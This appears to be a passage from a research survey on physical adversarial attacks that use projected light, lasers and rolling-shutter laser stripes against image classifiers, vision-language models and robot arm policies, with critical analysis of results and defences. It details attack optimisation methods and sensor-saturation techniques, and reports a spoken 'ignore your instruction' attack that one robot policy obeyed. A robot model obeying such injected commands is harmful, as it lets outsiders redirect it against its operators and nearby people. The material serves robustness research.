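Trying patterns on the real object and keeping those that work is slow. *SPAA* (Huang and Ling, 2020) calculates that working out a single improvement step for a 256 × 256 pattern this way would take 196,608 projections and photographs. The main methods instead build a model of the projector, object and camera, and use that model to search for the pattern. Three early methods differ in how they build the model.

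In SLAP, Lovisotto and colleagues tried to hide a stop sign from a car's recognition software by projecting a pattern onto it. They first projected 27 plain colours onto the sign and filmed the results, pausing after each colour because the camera took several frames to settle. They then trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the colours of the surface and the projection. Finally, they searched for a pattern that would work under many simulated changes of distance, angle and lighting.

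In dim conditions, the sign went undetected in up to 99% of video frames. Some patterns also worked against Google's image recognition service, although the researchers had no access to its model. The 99% figure is a best case, and success depended on the surrounding light. A stop sign is an easier target than most objects a robot handles, because it is flat and doesn't move.

SPAA learns the whole process from examples:

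1. The attacker projects 500 images onto the scene and photographs each one, which takes about three minutes.
2. A neural network called PCNet learns to predict the photograph from the projected image. One part learns where each projector pixel lands, and the other learns how its colour changes.
3. Starting from plain grey, the software adjusts the pattern in 50 steps, using the classifier's gradients. If the classifier is less than 90% confident in the chosen wrong label, or the change in the image is below a set size, the step strengthens the attack. Otherwise, it makes the pattern fainter.
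4. The attacker projects the finished pattern.

Huang and Ling tested this on 13 scenes and compared it with two simpler methods. One edits the photograph digitally, then finds the projection that would come closest to the edited picture. The other projects a single coloured square. The table gives the range of success rates across three classifiers.

| Method | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
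| SPAA, faintest setting | 42–73% | 85–100% |
| SPAA, strongest setting | 77–98% | 100% |
| Digital edit, then projection | 20–41% | 85–100% |
| One coloured square | 0% | 8–23% |

The digital edit did as well as SPAA's faintest setting in untargeted attacks, so modelling the projector mattered mainly for producing a chosen error. The digital edit fell short partly because it included changes that no projector could make, such as a pattern in a shadow the projector's light doesn't reach. Huang and Ling list sensitivity to the surrounding light as a limitation of SPAA.

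OPAD, the method of Gnanasambandam and colleagues, uses the formula above. Six photographs are enough to estimate the formula's parts for each pixel. The software then runs a standard digital attack, and after each step it removes any change that the projector can't produce. In a test that tried to make a classifier mistake a book for each of 15 other things, OPAD succeeded with 10, while a method that applied the same colour correction across the whole image succeeded with three.

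In its main test, OPAD succeeded in 31 of 64 targeted attacks. Success varied widely by object, with all 16 attacks working on a cardigan, 8 of 16 on a ball, 4 of 16 on a mug and 3 of 16 on a teddy. The classifier mattered much less, with 17 of 32 attacks succeeding against one and 14 of 32 against the other. These results support the researchers' argument that the object's surface often limits whether an attack can work. They expect fabrics and rough surfaces to be easy targets, and shiny or strongly coloured ones to be hard.

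They also conclude that the pattern can't go unnoticed, because it has to be strong enough to survive the losses between projector and camera. SPAA's patterns are fainter, but "stealthy" in these papers means a small measured difference between two photographs. None of the three main experiments tested whether a person standing beside the object would notice the projector or its beam.

### When the camera moves

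A pattern that works from one camera position can fail from another. The object may hide part of the pattern, highlights move across shiny surfaces, and the parts still visible change shape in the image. PCNet learns the scene from a single camera position, so SPAA searches for a pattern using only that view.

A robot arm's wrist camera records the object from a new position in almost every image, so a projected pattern has to work from many positions. In a 15-second attempt with about nine sets of images, a pattern that fools a model from 75% of positions would leave about two usable wrist images on average. One may be enough for the arm to correct its path. A fixed third-person camera is easier to fool, at least until the gripper moves the object or blocks the beam.

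In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a first step towards tolerating camera movement. Their method still searches from one camera position, but it concentrates the pattern on the parts of the object that most affect the classifier's answer. A change of view is less likely to hide these parts than to hide the background. The method also searches for one pattern that fools several classifiers together, by reducing the sum of their scores for the correct label.

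The tests covered ten objects from seven camera settings: the original, turns of 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and two changes of zoom. The table gives the average untargeted success over all seven. The last column gives the perceived colour change at the strongest attack setting; a lower number means a less visible pattern.

| Method | Success | Colour change |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 64.7% | 4.63 |
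| CAPAA, made for one classifier at a time | 61.8% | 3.92 |
| CAPAA without concentrating the pattern | 82.0% | 4.66 |
| CAPAA | 82.0% | 3.83 |

Concentrating the pattern made it less visible but didn't raise the average success rate. All of the improvement in success rate came from attacking several classifiers together, and some of that may be due to the scoring. SPAA's percentages fit 630 results per strength setting, compared with 210 for CAPAA. Testing each of SPAA's three patterns on all three classifiers, including the two it wasn't made for, would give three times as many results. CAPAA's 17-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it works better with a moving camera.

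CAPAA also did poorly against a vision transformer, the type of image model that many VLA models use. In a test with a teddy, it fooled the transformer in 75% of cases from the original camera position, but in no more than 20% at any strength once the camera moved. Against four classifiers that the search had not used, its success rate ranged from 29% to 58%, only two to four percentage points above SPAA's. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on camera position and suggest including several positions in the search.

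Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, did this. They photograph the scene from 18 positions under several projected patterns and build a three-dimensional model from the photographs. The model consists of many small, soft-edged discs, each with its own position, colour and roughness, and it also includes the projector. The software can then calculate how any pattern would look from any position. For an untargeted attack, it searches for the pattern that minimises:

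loss = average over views of Σ w(k) × score of the correct label from classifier k

Here w(k) is the weight given to each classifier. Building the model takes about 15 minutes on a laptop, and the search takes another 30 to 45. Han and colleagues then tested the patterns on five real scenes, each from 20 new camera positions, with three classifiers.

| Method | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
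| SPAA | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| CAPAA | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| VIPA, made for one classifier at a time | 67.1% | 21.8% |
| VIPA | 74.9% | 32.0% |

This comparison tested SPAA's patterns only on the classifiers they were made for, and SPAA did about as well as CAPAA in untargeted attacks. This result supports the suspicion about the earlier study's scoring.

The best evidence that extra views help is a test on three other scenes, in which Han and colleagues varied only the number of views in the search.

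| Views in the search | 1 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted success | 50.7% | 68.5% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| Targeted success | 10.2% | 20.7% | 29.4% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

Success rises at every step, though the pattern also becomes slightly more visible. The full method scored 90.9% here but 74.9% on the five main scenes, so the choice of scene also makes a large difference. Some untargeted successes may not be due to the pattern. The researchers define the correct label as the one a classifier gives from most positions under grey light, so a position that already produced a different label would count as a success. This problem is less likely to affect the targeted results.

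VIPA's tests also cover a narrower range of views than a wrist camera would see. In the one scene with detailed camera positions, the camera stayed between 63 and 75 centimetres from the object and never more than 18 degrees above or below it. A wrist camera often approaches from above and keeps moving towards the object until the gripper is almost touching it. The gripper also enters the beam, so part of the pattern falls on the gripper instead of the object.

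The object also has to stay still. Even a slight accidental movement often forced the researchers to start again, so an attack on a robot would have to work before the gripper moves the object. Dark objects are also a problem because they reflect too little light for an accurate three-dimensional model.

### Shaped light against vision-language models

Later work moved from ordinary classifiers to vision-language models, which are closer to the models inside many robot policies. CLIP, one of the best known, was trained to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the label that fits it best. LLaVA and BLIP-2 can describe pictures or answer questions about them. Both use CLIP-type image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers.

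*When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV 2025, introduced the Illumination Transformation Attack. The attack adds three light sources to a photograph, each with the same soft edge as the patch of light in *Eva-VLA*. Like *Eva-VLA*, it uses a CMA-ES search, which tries up to 4,000 settings for the position, strength and radius of the sources. An image-generating model called IC-Light then redraws the photograph as if those lights had been present. The search penalises images that look too different from the original.

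In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a single coloured triangle instead. A genetic algorithm searches over nine numbers: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the corners. It combines and randomly alters the most harmful triangles found so far.

Both studies used the same 300 photographs. The table gives the share that each version of CLIP labelled correctly.

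| CLIP version | Original photographs | Random relighting | Optimised relighting | Optimised triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

Random relighting causes 36% to 62% of the loss that optimised relighting does, so the search increases the loss, but many errors occur without it. Some errors may come from IC-Light rather than from the light, because a model that redraws a whole picture can alter details that real light would not. Zhao and colleagues did not test random triangles, so their results don't show how much their search contributed.

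The triangle is more harmful than the relighting, but it may not behave like light, because the software lays the colour over the photograph at 50% opacity. With ordinary blending, a dark blue triangle would darken white paper, which a real beam can't do.

Zhao and colleagues also tested real light. They shone a torch through a coloured plastic sheet and a triangular paper cut-out, and filmed each scene for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. The light made some models mistake a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. These tests show that cheap equipment can cause such errors, but the paper mostly presents selected successes, which reveal little about how often the errors would occur.

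OpenAI CLIP was the most vulnerable model in the digital test, but Zhao and colleagues cite it as one against which the attack had a lower success rate under the real torch. A model's digital score is therefore a poor guide to its vulnerability to real light.

### Would these attacks work on a robot policy?

The strongest reason to expect some transfer is that lights found with CLIP also caused errors in larger models. Both teams reused the images they had made against CLIP encoders on models such as LLaVA and BLIP-2, without searching again for each model. Accuracy on questions about the images fell by 20 to 26 percentage points with relighting and by 38 to 57 with the triangle.

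But those larger models contained the same kinds of encoder that the attack had targeted. Many VLA models contain related encoders, though their developers often train them further on robot recordings, which may change how the encoders respond to light. A wrong label also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong movement, because a policy can pick up a mug without naming it, especially if it relies on remembered positions. Conversely, light that leaves the label unchanged could still shift the apparent position of an edge enough to spoil a grasp.

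None of these studies of classifiers and vision-language models ran a robot policy. *Eva-VLA* comes closest, but it ran its search directly on robot policies, so it doesn't show whether a light found with CLIP would also work on them. Other researchers have tested projection on a robot arm directly.

To test transfer, researchers could optimise a light against a public encoder and then shine it on the workspace of a robot whose policy is built on that encoder. They would need to compare its effect with that of random light of the same size and strength, and to run the test both with the original encoder and with a version trained further on robot recordings.

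## Lasers and projectors used against a robot's cameras

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested laser and projector attacks on a real robot arm in *Phantom Menace*. The arm failed in 38 of 40 attempts under the projector attack, compared with 7 of 40 without an attack. In simulation, projection had barely affected three of the four policies they tested, so the effect of a simulated light attack can differ greatly from that of a real one.

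The study, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, covers eight attacks on a robot's sensors. Three of them use light against the cameras: a blinding laser, a projected image, and coloured stripes from a pulsed laser. The other five use electromagnetic interference, blur caused by ultrasound, or false signals to the robot's microphone. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker has only black-box access to the policy and doesn't know which cameras the robot uses. They argue that such attacks are stealthy because the attacker can start and stop them at will.

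### How the three attacks work

A laser pointed into the lens can saturate the sensor, so that its pixels reach their maximum value. Even a single-colour laser can turn the whole image white, because the colour filter on each pixel lets through some light of other colours, as Yan, Xu and colleagues explain in *Rolling Colors* (2022), a study of attacks on traffic light recognition. In one sensor they describe, the green pixels convert about 60% of green light into a signal, and the red and blue pixels convert less than 10%.

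A green laser can tint a camera's image at low power and erase it at high power. For example, if the green pixels convert 60% of green light into signal and the red and blue pixels convert 6%, a laser that just saturates the green pixels brings the others to a tenth of their maximum, so the image turns green. A laser ten times as strong saturates all three, and the image turns white. Yan and colleagues found that laser light on one part of an image can also make the camera's automatic white balance shift the colours of the rest.

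The attacker has to hit the camera's lens, which is feasible even from a distance. Yan and colleagues mounted a laser on a telescope and aimed it by hand at a camera in a moving car, 40 to 80 metres away. They kept the light on the camera in 77 of 88 trials. A robot's fixed third-person camera would be easier to hit than one in a moving car. In the researchers' stationary tests, the attack worked mostly within 45 degrees of the direction the camera faced, so a wrist camera would often turn beyond that angle. The 0.5 to 1 watt laser can also injure the eyes of anyone near the robot.

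A projector can cast a false image onto the scene or straight into the lens. Projecting onto the scene has the limits already described for attacks on image classifiers, because dark and strongly coloured surfaces reflect too little of the pattern. Projecting into the lens avoids this problem. Sun, Huang and Wei (2024) used a laser to draw on traffic signs in *Embodied Laser Attack*, but Lu and colleagues aimed theirs at the camera.

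The stripes depend on the rolling shutter found in most cheap cameras, which exposes the image one row at a time from top to bottom. A laser that switches on briefly reaches only the rows that the camera is exposing at that moment, and leaves a coloured stripe across them. If the camera moves on to the next row after a fixed row time, the width of the stripe is:

stripe width in rows = time the laser is on ÷ row time

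A camera that records 30 images a second, each with 1,080 rows, has a row time of 1 ÷ (30 × 1,080) seconds, or about 31 microseconds. If the laser is on for 11.1 milliseconds, the stripe covers 360 rows, a third of the image.

The formula leaves out exposure time. Each row collects light for some time, and the exposures of neighbouring rows overlap. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the same pulse also partly lights about 320 further rows, so the stripe becomes a soft band over almost two-thirds of the image. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021) reports that long exposures weaken the effect and give the attacker less control. The stripes should therefore be sharpest in a bright room, where the camera needs only a short exposure.

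*They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) describes rolling-shutter attacks with an inexpensive off-the-shelf laser. Timing the laser is harder, because keeping a stripe in one place takes one pulse per image, which requires knowing the camera's exact frame rate. Yan and colleagues add that nobody can predict where the stripe will fall without seeing the camera's images. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the camera, and such an attacker would produce stripes that drift. If the robot's policy uses a new image only every second or two, whether the stripe covers the object would then be a matter of chance.

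### From a recorded pattern to a simulated attack

Lu and colleagues call their method "Real-Sim-Real", because it starts with real light, moves to simulation and ends on a real arm:

1. They shone a laser into a camera and recorded the resulting pattern. For projection, they recorded images cast onto a white background. For the stripes, they took over the simulation method of Yan and colleagues.
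2. They added these patterns to the camera images in LIBERO at three strengths: weak, medium and strong.
3. They ran OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast on the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites. (π0-fast is a version of π0 that outputs its actions as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs text.)
4. They used the settings found in simulation to attack a real arm.

For the blinding laser, the software mixes the camera image with the recorded pattern:

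new image = (1 − α) × original image + α × laser pattern

The laser pattern's weight, α, is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, so even the strongest setting keeps a tenth of each pixel's original value. At that setting, where the pattern is pure white, neighbouring pixels with values of 200 and 100 (out of 255) become about 250 and 240. A person would hardly see the difference, but the policy still receives it. The simulated attack is therefore closer to heavy glare than to full saturation, in which the sensor would record 255 for both pixels.

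The simulated projection lays a semi-transparent picture over part of the camera image, at a chosen position and an opacity of 10%, 50% or 90%, and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The simulated stripe adds colour to the middle third of the image's rows and caps pixel values at the maximum. None of the three simulations includes a camera that adjusts its exposure or white balance in response.

### Results in simulation

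The table gives average success rates over the four suites, calculated from the results for each suite.

| Policy | No attack | Blinding: weak / medium / strong | Projection: weak / medium / strong | Stripes: weak / medium / strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 73.8 / 52.5 / 0.0% | 71.8 / 42.5 / 39.3% | 51.7 / 24.4 / 5.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.9 / 94.9 / 47.6% | 97.1 / 95.8 / 93.3% | 95.1 / 90.3 / 83.0% |
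| π0 | 94.2% | 93.1 / 91.7 / 52.8% | 91.5 / 90.7 / 91.2% | 92.8 / 90.2 / 76.1% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 87.9 / 84.0 / 61.3% | 86.5 / 85.1 / 84.2% | 83.6 / 79.5 / 77.5% |

Differences of two or three points mean little here. Weak blinding appears to help π0-fast, for example, which is probably chance.

OpenVLA was by far the most vulnerable policy, as it was in LIBERO-Plus. Medium-strength attacks of any kind had little effect on the other three, and even strong projection hardly affected them. Under strong projection, π0 completed 97.8% of attempts on Spatial, 97.8% on Object, 92.2% on Goal and 77.0% on Long. Only the result on Long was clearly lower than without an attack, when π0 completed 85.2%.

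Strong blinding did much more damage, and its effect varied widely between suites.

| Policy under strong blinding | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.8% | 5.6% | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| π0 | 57.0% | 78.0% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| π0-fast | 62.0% | 85.0% | 62.0% | 36.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT did best of the four on Spatial and Goal but almost always failed on Object, which was the easiest suite for both versions of π0. So a policy's result on one suite is a poor guide to its general performance under glare.

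Lu and colleagues attribute much of the newer policies' resistance to their use of several cameras. They do not state whether the software altered images from both cameras or only one, so this explanation is hard to assess. If the wrist camera's images were unaltered, the results mainly measure how well a policy works with one good view.

They also suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorised which actions belong to which scene and instruction. Their attacks on the microphone give some support for this, at least for OpenVLA-OFT. When they replaced the instruction with the word "None", OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6% of attempts on Object, much as it had without an instruction in LIBERO-Plus. On Goal, where the same scene can go with different tasks, it completed only 10.2%. If a policy can complete a task without a meaningful instruction, it may also be able to do so with only a faint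 image.

### Results on the real arm

For the physical tests, Lu and colleagues used a Franka Panda arm with one camera facing the table and another on the gripper. They steered the arm by remote control for an hour to record demonstrations of picking up and placing a block, then trained the four policies further on these recordings. The table shows the number of successes in ten attempts.

| Policy | No attack | Blinding laser | Projection | Laser stripes |
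|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| π0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| π0-fast | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three attacks were highly effective. Even with only ten attempts, a fall from ten successes to one or none is too large to be chance. OpenVLA's results are weaker evidence, because it failed half the time even without an attack.

The robot failed in four ways: the gripper opened and dropped the object it was holding, the arm or gripper hit objects or other parts of the surroundings, the gripper picked up the wrong object, and the arm moved erratically. Lu and colleagues give no counts for these failures, and the list covers all eight attacks, so it is unclear how often light caused each one. As in the FLARE tests, picking up the wrong object does not show that an attacker could control the robot, because nobody had chosen that object beforehand.

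Lu and colleagues also did not repeat the physical tests with the projector showing plain white or a harmless picture. Almost any strong light from that direction might have had the same effect.

### Did the simulation predict the physical results?

Attacks lowered success in both the physical tests and the simulation, but by different amounts, so the "strong alignment" that Lu and colleagues report holds only for the direction of the effect. In simulation, π0's worst success rate under strong projection was 77%. If its true success rate under real projection were the same, the chance of seeing one success or fewer in ten attempts would be about 1 in 70,000.

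In simulation, strong projection harmed the three newer policies less than strong stripes did. On the real arm, neither attack was clearly more harmful, as the four policies together succeeded twice under projection and three times under stripes. π0-fast, which performed well under all simulated projections and stripes, never succeeded under either on the real arm.

The simulation matched the real results much more closely for one of the microphone attacks, in which a false voice told the robot to ignore its instruction and not to move. OpenVLA-OFT obeyed the voice in nearly all simulated attempts and in all ten real ones. π0 and π0-fast mostly carried on with the task in simulation, and each completed it in nine of ten real attempts. Speech recognition turns the voice into text before it reaches the policy, so the policy receives much the same input in simulation and in reality. No similar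 step makes the simulated and real versions of a projected image alike.

#### Possible explanations

The paper does not test why the real projection was so much more harmful. The real light may have been stronger. An opacity of 90% doesn't correspond to any specific projector brightness, and Lu and colleagues don't report the projector's brightness or the laser's power. They also don't say whether the projector lit the table or shone into the lens. Light in the lens could spread glare over the whole image, whereas the simulated picture affects only the area it covers.

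The cameras' automatic controls could have added to the attack's effect by darkening or tinting the rest of the image, as they can under a spotlight. Lu and colleagues do not report the camera settings, so it is unknown whether this happened on the real arm.

The simulation also adds light in a simplified way. It mixes stored pixel values, which gamma encoding has already altered. It also uses a pattern recorded on a flat white surface, whereas a real pattern changes with the colour and shape of whatever it falls on. It leaves out the physical constraints that Liu and colleagues list, such as viewing angle and obstructions. Most of these simplifications should make the simulated attack stronger than a real one, so they are unlikely to explain this result.

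Another possibility is that the policies on the real arm were more fragile because they were trained on only an hour of recordings from one table. The amount of data alone is not an obvious problem, since an hour would give 120 to 180 demonstrations of a single task if each took 20 to 30 seconds, and LIBERO has 50 per task. How much a policy can rely on memory may matter more. A policy in LIBERO can often succeed by repeating a familiar movement, but if the block's position varied more on the real table, the policy there would have needed a usable image to find the block.

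The gap between simulated and real results also appeared under an electromagnetic attack that adds no light to the scene, which suggests that glare and exposure aren't the whole explanation. The attack corrupts data on its way from the camera to the computer, so that one strip of the image goes missing and another appears twice. π0 completed 76% of attempts under the strong simulated version but none of ten on the real arm. Either the policies on the real arm were more fragile, or the physical attacks were generally harsher than their simulated versions.

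Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by adding the simulated projection to the real arm's camera images in software. If the arm failed, the policy would be the weak point, and if it kept working, the simulated light would be too mild. Saving the camera images during a physical attack would also show how much of the scene remained visible.

Until someone does this, a good score under simulated projection is weak evidence that a policy can withstand a real projector. FLARE's simulated lamps may be more realistic in this respect, because its simulator calculates how the light falls on each surface instead of overlaying a picture on the image. However, it leaves out the camera's response.

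### Training on attacked images

Lu and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a policy trains on attacked images to learn to act correctly despite the attacks. They first trained each policy on clean recordings, then on a mix in which 30% of the data was attacked. They picked attacks at random from all six camera attacks and varied their strength at random. Ordinary colour augmentation, by contrast, changes the brightness or colour of images without imitating particular attacks.

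The table shows OpenVLA's success rates before and after this training, under medium attacks in simulation.

| Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 → 81.8% | 88.4 → 85.4% | 79.2 → 76.8% | 53.7 → 50.6% |
| Blinding laser | 68.2 → 78.8% | 61.0 → 84.0% | 64.4 → 76.6% | 16.4 → 42.2% |
| Projection | 59.4 → 66.2% | 70.0 → 74.4% | 26.4 → 28.4% | 14.0 → 11.8% |
| Laser stripes | 44.6 → 82.0% | 34.0 → 85.2% | 17.4 → 69.2% | 1.6 → 36.2% |

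The training almost removed the effect of stripes on Spatial and Object and greatly reduced it on the other two suites, but it helped little against projection. OpenVLA did slightly worse under projection on Long, and several other results also fell by about a point, although the paper claims an improvement "across the board" under medium attacks.

A likely reason for the difference is that the simulated stripe always covers the same rows with a smooth band of colour, which a policy can learn to discount. A projected picture has edges and shapes that the policy has to tell apart from real objects, and OpenVLA, with only one camera, has no second view to check them against. The amount of training data can't explain the difference, because the policy should have received about as many images with stripes as with projections.

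The training reduced performance only slightly under normal conditions. Lu and colleagues put the average loss at about 3%, but their results imply about 1.4 percentage points. OpenVLA lost 2.9 points and π0 lost 2.4, while OpenVLA-OFT lost less than one and π0-fast lost none.

These gains may not carry over to other attacks. Lu and colleagues describe the attacks as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the normal training data, but the policies were retrained on all six kinds. A fairer test would leave one kind out of the retraining and then attack with it. The results also cover only medium-strength attacks, although strong blinding did the most damage to the newer policies.

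The simulated results also provide little evidence of whether the extra training would help on a real arm, where it is needed most. Under medium projection in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast already completed between 85% and 96% of attempts before the extra training, so they had little room to improve. On the real arm, the same three policies succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts under projection. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the physical attacks on the retrained policies.

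## Training on altered colours, and the loss of colour vision

Developers can prepare a policy for unfamiliar light by also training it on altered copies of its training recordings, a technique called augmentation. The software changes the brightness or colour of each image but keeps the recorded movement, so the policy learns to make the same movement for both images. Lu and colleagues used copies that imitated particular attacks. General colour changes are simpler, because the developer doesn't have to know what the attacker will do. But a policy trained this way may stop using colour, even when the task depends on it.

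Watanabe and colleagues found this problem in a common recipe and proposed another that avoids it for SmolVLA, though not clearly for π0.5.

### Two recipes

They call the common recipe Naive-Aug and their own ChromaGuard. The recipes differ only in hue, which is an angle on a colour wheel with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. For the other four properties, a factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged.

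| Property | Naive-Aug | ChromaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Shift of up to 180 degrees either way | No change |
| Saturation | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Brightness | 0.2 to 3 | 0.2 to 3 |
| Contrast | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Sharpness | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The paper presents ChromaGuard as adversarial training, with this objective:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max over φ of L(f(T(x; φ)), y) ]

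Here x is an image, y is the recorded movement, and T(x; φ) is the image after the changes φ. L measures the error of the policy f, and w stands for the policy's weights. The recipe draws the changes at random from the ranges in the table. Taken literally, the formula would require a search at every training step for the change that the current policy handles worst, but the paper describes no such search.

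Training on randomly sampled colour changes reduces the average error, which can hide a large error under the worst one. If a policy has an error of 0.1 under nine changes and 2 under the tenth, its average error is only 0.29. ChromaGuard is therefore ordinary augmentation with wide ranges, and its training doesn't guarantee a small error under the worst lamp.

### An apparent cure in simulation

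Naive-Aug made SmolVLA almost immune to the spotlights in simulation. The optimised lamps had reduced the undefended version to zero on all three suites.

| Suite | Undefended, normal light | Naive-Aug, normal light | Naive-Aug, random lamps | Naive-Aug, optimised lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.0% | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Object | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

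The protection lowered success on LIBERO-10 in normal light by eight points. With 500 attempts per condition, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper does not state whether the search for the worst lamp was run again on the Naive-Aug policy. If it was, it found nothing clearly worse than a random lamp in 300 trials, which is strong evidence of resistance. If the lamps came from the search on the undefended policy, the last column shows only that lamps chosen to defeat that policy don't defeat Naive-Aug. The results under random lamps are safer evidence because those lamps cover the full range of colours. They could still miss a rare harmful setting, since a type of lamp that makes up 1% of the range would appear in only about five of 500 attempts.

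ChromaGuard does not appear in the simulated results at all. Its evidence comes entirely from the physical arm.

### The greyscale test

To find out how Naive-Aug became resistant, Watanabe and colleagues removed all colour from the images and reran the simulated tasks. The undefended policy fell to 0% on Spatial, 10% on Object and 0% on LIBERO-10. The Naive-Aug policy scored 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8%, about as well as in colour. They concluded that training had turned the policy into a "shape-biased, grayscale processor".

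The greyscale test shows that the policy can do these tasks without colour, but not that it ignores colour when colour is available. The result is unsurprising, because the policy had trained on some almost grey images, produced by saturation factors near 0. ChromaGuard uses the same saturation range and might pass the test too, but nobody has reported trying it.

The undefended policy's failure is also ambiguous. The policy may depend on colour to find objects, or it may fail only because it has never received a grey image. Measuring the use of colour requires a task that is impossible without it.

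### The red ball or the blue ball

The two-ball task on the physical arm meets this condition, because the balls differ only in colour. The policies were trained on 240 demonstrations covering every arrangement of the two balls over four starting positions.

In normal light, SmolVLA with Naive-Aug succeeded in 39 of 80 attempts (48.8%), compared with 78.8% for the undefended version. It grasped the wrong ball in 37 of its 41 failures (90.2%). When it did grasp a ball, it chose the right one 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss.

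This happens because the training changes the colours in the image but not the instruction or the recorded movement. If the software shifts all hues by 120 degrees, the red ball turns green and the blue ball turns red. The policy then trains on an image in which "pick up the red ball" means going to the green ball and ignoring the red one. Over the full range of shifts, each ball appears in every colour equally often, so the policy can't tell from colour alone which ball the instruction means.

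Some colour information survives, because the blue ball always stays 240 degrees ahead of the red one on the colour wheel. A policy could in principle learn this relation, or use another object of known colour as a reference, but SmolVLA apparently did neither. The fault may also lie outside its vision, because a policy could learn that the colour words don't tell it which ball to take and still distinguish the two colours. "Colour blindness" describes the behaviour well, but the experiment doesn't show what causes it.

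No single lamp could produce that exchange of colours. The light would need over eight times as much green as red to make the red ball from the earlier two-ball calculation record as green, but more red than green to make the blue ball record as red. Naive-Aug loses the use of colour partly because it must handle images that no single lamp can create.

### Results on the physical arm

Watanabe and colleagues first reported results from 20 attempts per condition with a single red ball and 40 with two balls. The table shows these results in normal light and under the spotlight.

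| Policy and training | One ball: normal / spotlight | Two balls: normal / spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, undefended | 70.0 / 0.0% | 77.5 / 27.5% |
| SmolVLA, Naive-Aug | 80.0 / 70.0% | 47.5 / 40.0% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 80.0 / 70.0% | 97.5 / 92.5% |
| π0.5, undefended | 75.0 / 30.0% | 47.5 / 12.5% |
| π0.5, Naive-Aug | 75.0 / 75.0% | 40.0 / 47.5% |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 70.0 / 75.0% | 55.0 / 70.0% |

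With one ball, the two recipes protected both policies about equally well, so these results give developers no reason to prefer ChromaGuard for a robot that never needs colour.

The team later doubled the number of attempts. Undefended SmolVLA then succeeded at the one-ball task in 67.5% of attempts in normal light (95% interval 52% to 80%) and 0% under the spotlight (0% to 9%). The next table compares the two sets of results for the two-ball task. The intervals use the Wilson method.

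| Two-ball task | 40 attempts | 80 attempts | 95% interval for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, undefended, normal | 77.5% | 78.8% | 69–86% |
| SmolVLA, undefended, spotlight | 27.5% | 21.3% | 14–31% |
| SmolVLA, Naive-Aug, normal | 47.5% | 48.8% | 38–60% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard, normal | 97.5% | 95.0% | 88–98% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard, spotlight | 92.5% | 88.8% | 80–94% |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard, normal | 55.0% | 51.3% | 40–62% |
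| π0.5, ChromaGuard, spotlight | 70.0% | 55.0% | 44–65% |

The SmolVLA results are stable, and ChromaGuard's advantage is far too large to be due to chance. ChromaGuard even beats the undefended policy in normal light by 16 points. Training on varied images seems to have made the policy better at the task in general, as well as more tolerant of the lamp.

The π0.5 results are much weaker. With 40 attempts, the policy appeared to do better under the spotlight than without it, but most of that gap disappears with 80. If the 80 attempts include the first 40, the policy succeeded under the spotlight 28 times in the first 40 and 16 times in the second 40. Chance alone would rarely produce that difference, so something about the set-up may have changed between the two sessions. The intervals don't account for such changes.

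An arm that always grasped a ball but chose it at random would also have a success rate of about 51.3%. In the first 40 attempts in normal light, the arm grasped the wrong ball in all 18 failures. ChromaGuard apparently restored π0.5's ability to grasp under the spotlight but did not enable it to choose the right ball reliably.

Watanabe and colleagues attribute this to π0.5's pretraining, because the undefended version also often took the wrong ball. But they don't test this, and π0.5 may instead have failed to follow the instruction. Fei and colleagues found that policies in LIBERO-Plus often went for the usual object when the instruction named another. An instruction such as "pick up the ball on the left" would separate the two explanations, because colour would not be the problem if π0.5 still chose at random.

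### Red and pink

In a harder test, SmolVLA had to choose between a red ball and a pink one. The balls have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard changes during training.

| Training | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 65.0% | 20.0% |
| Naive-Aug | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 82.5% | 72.5% |

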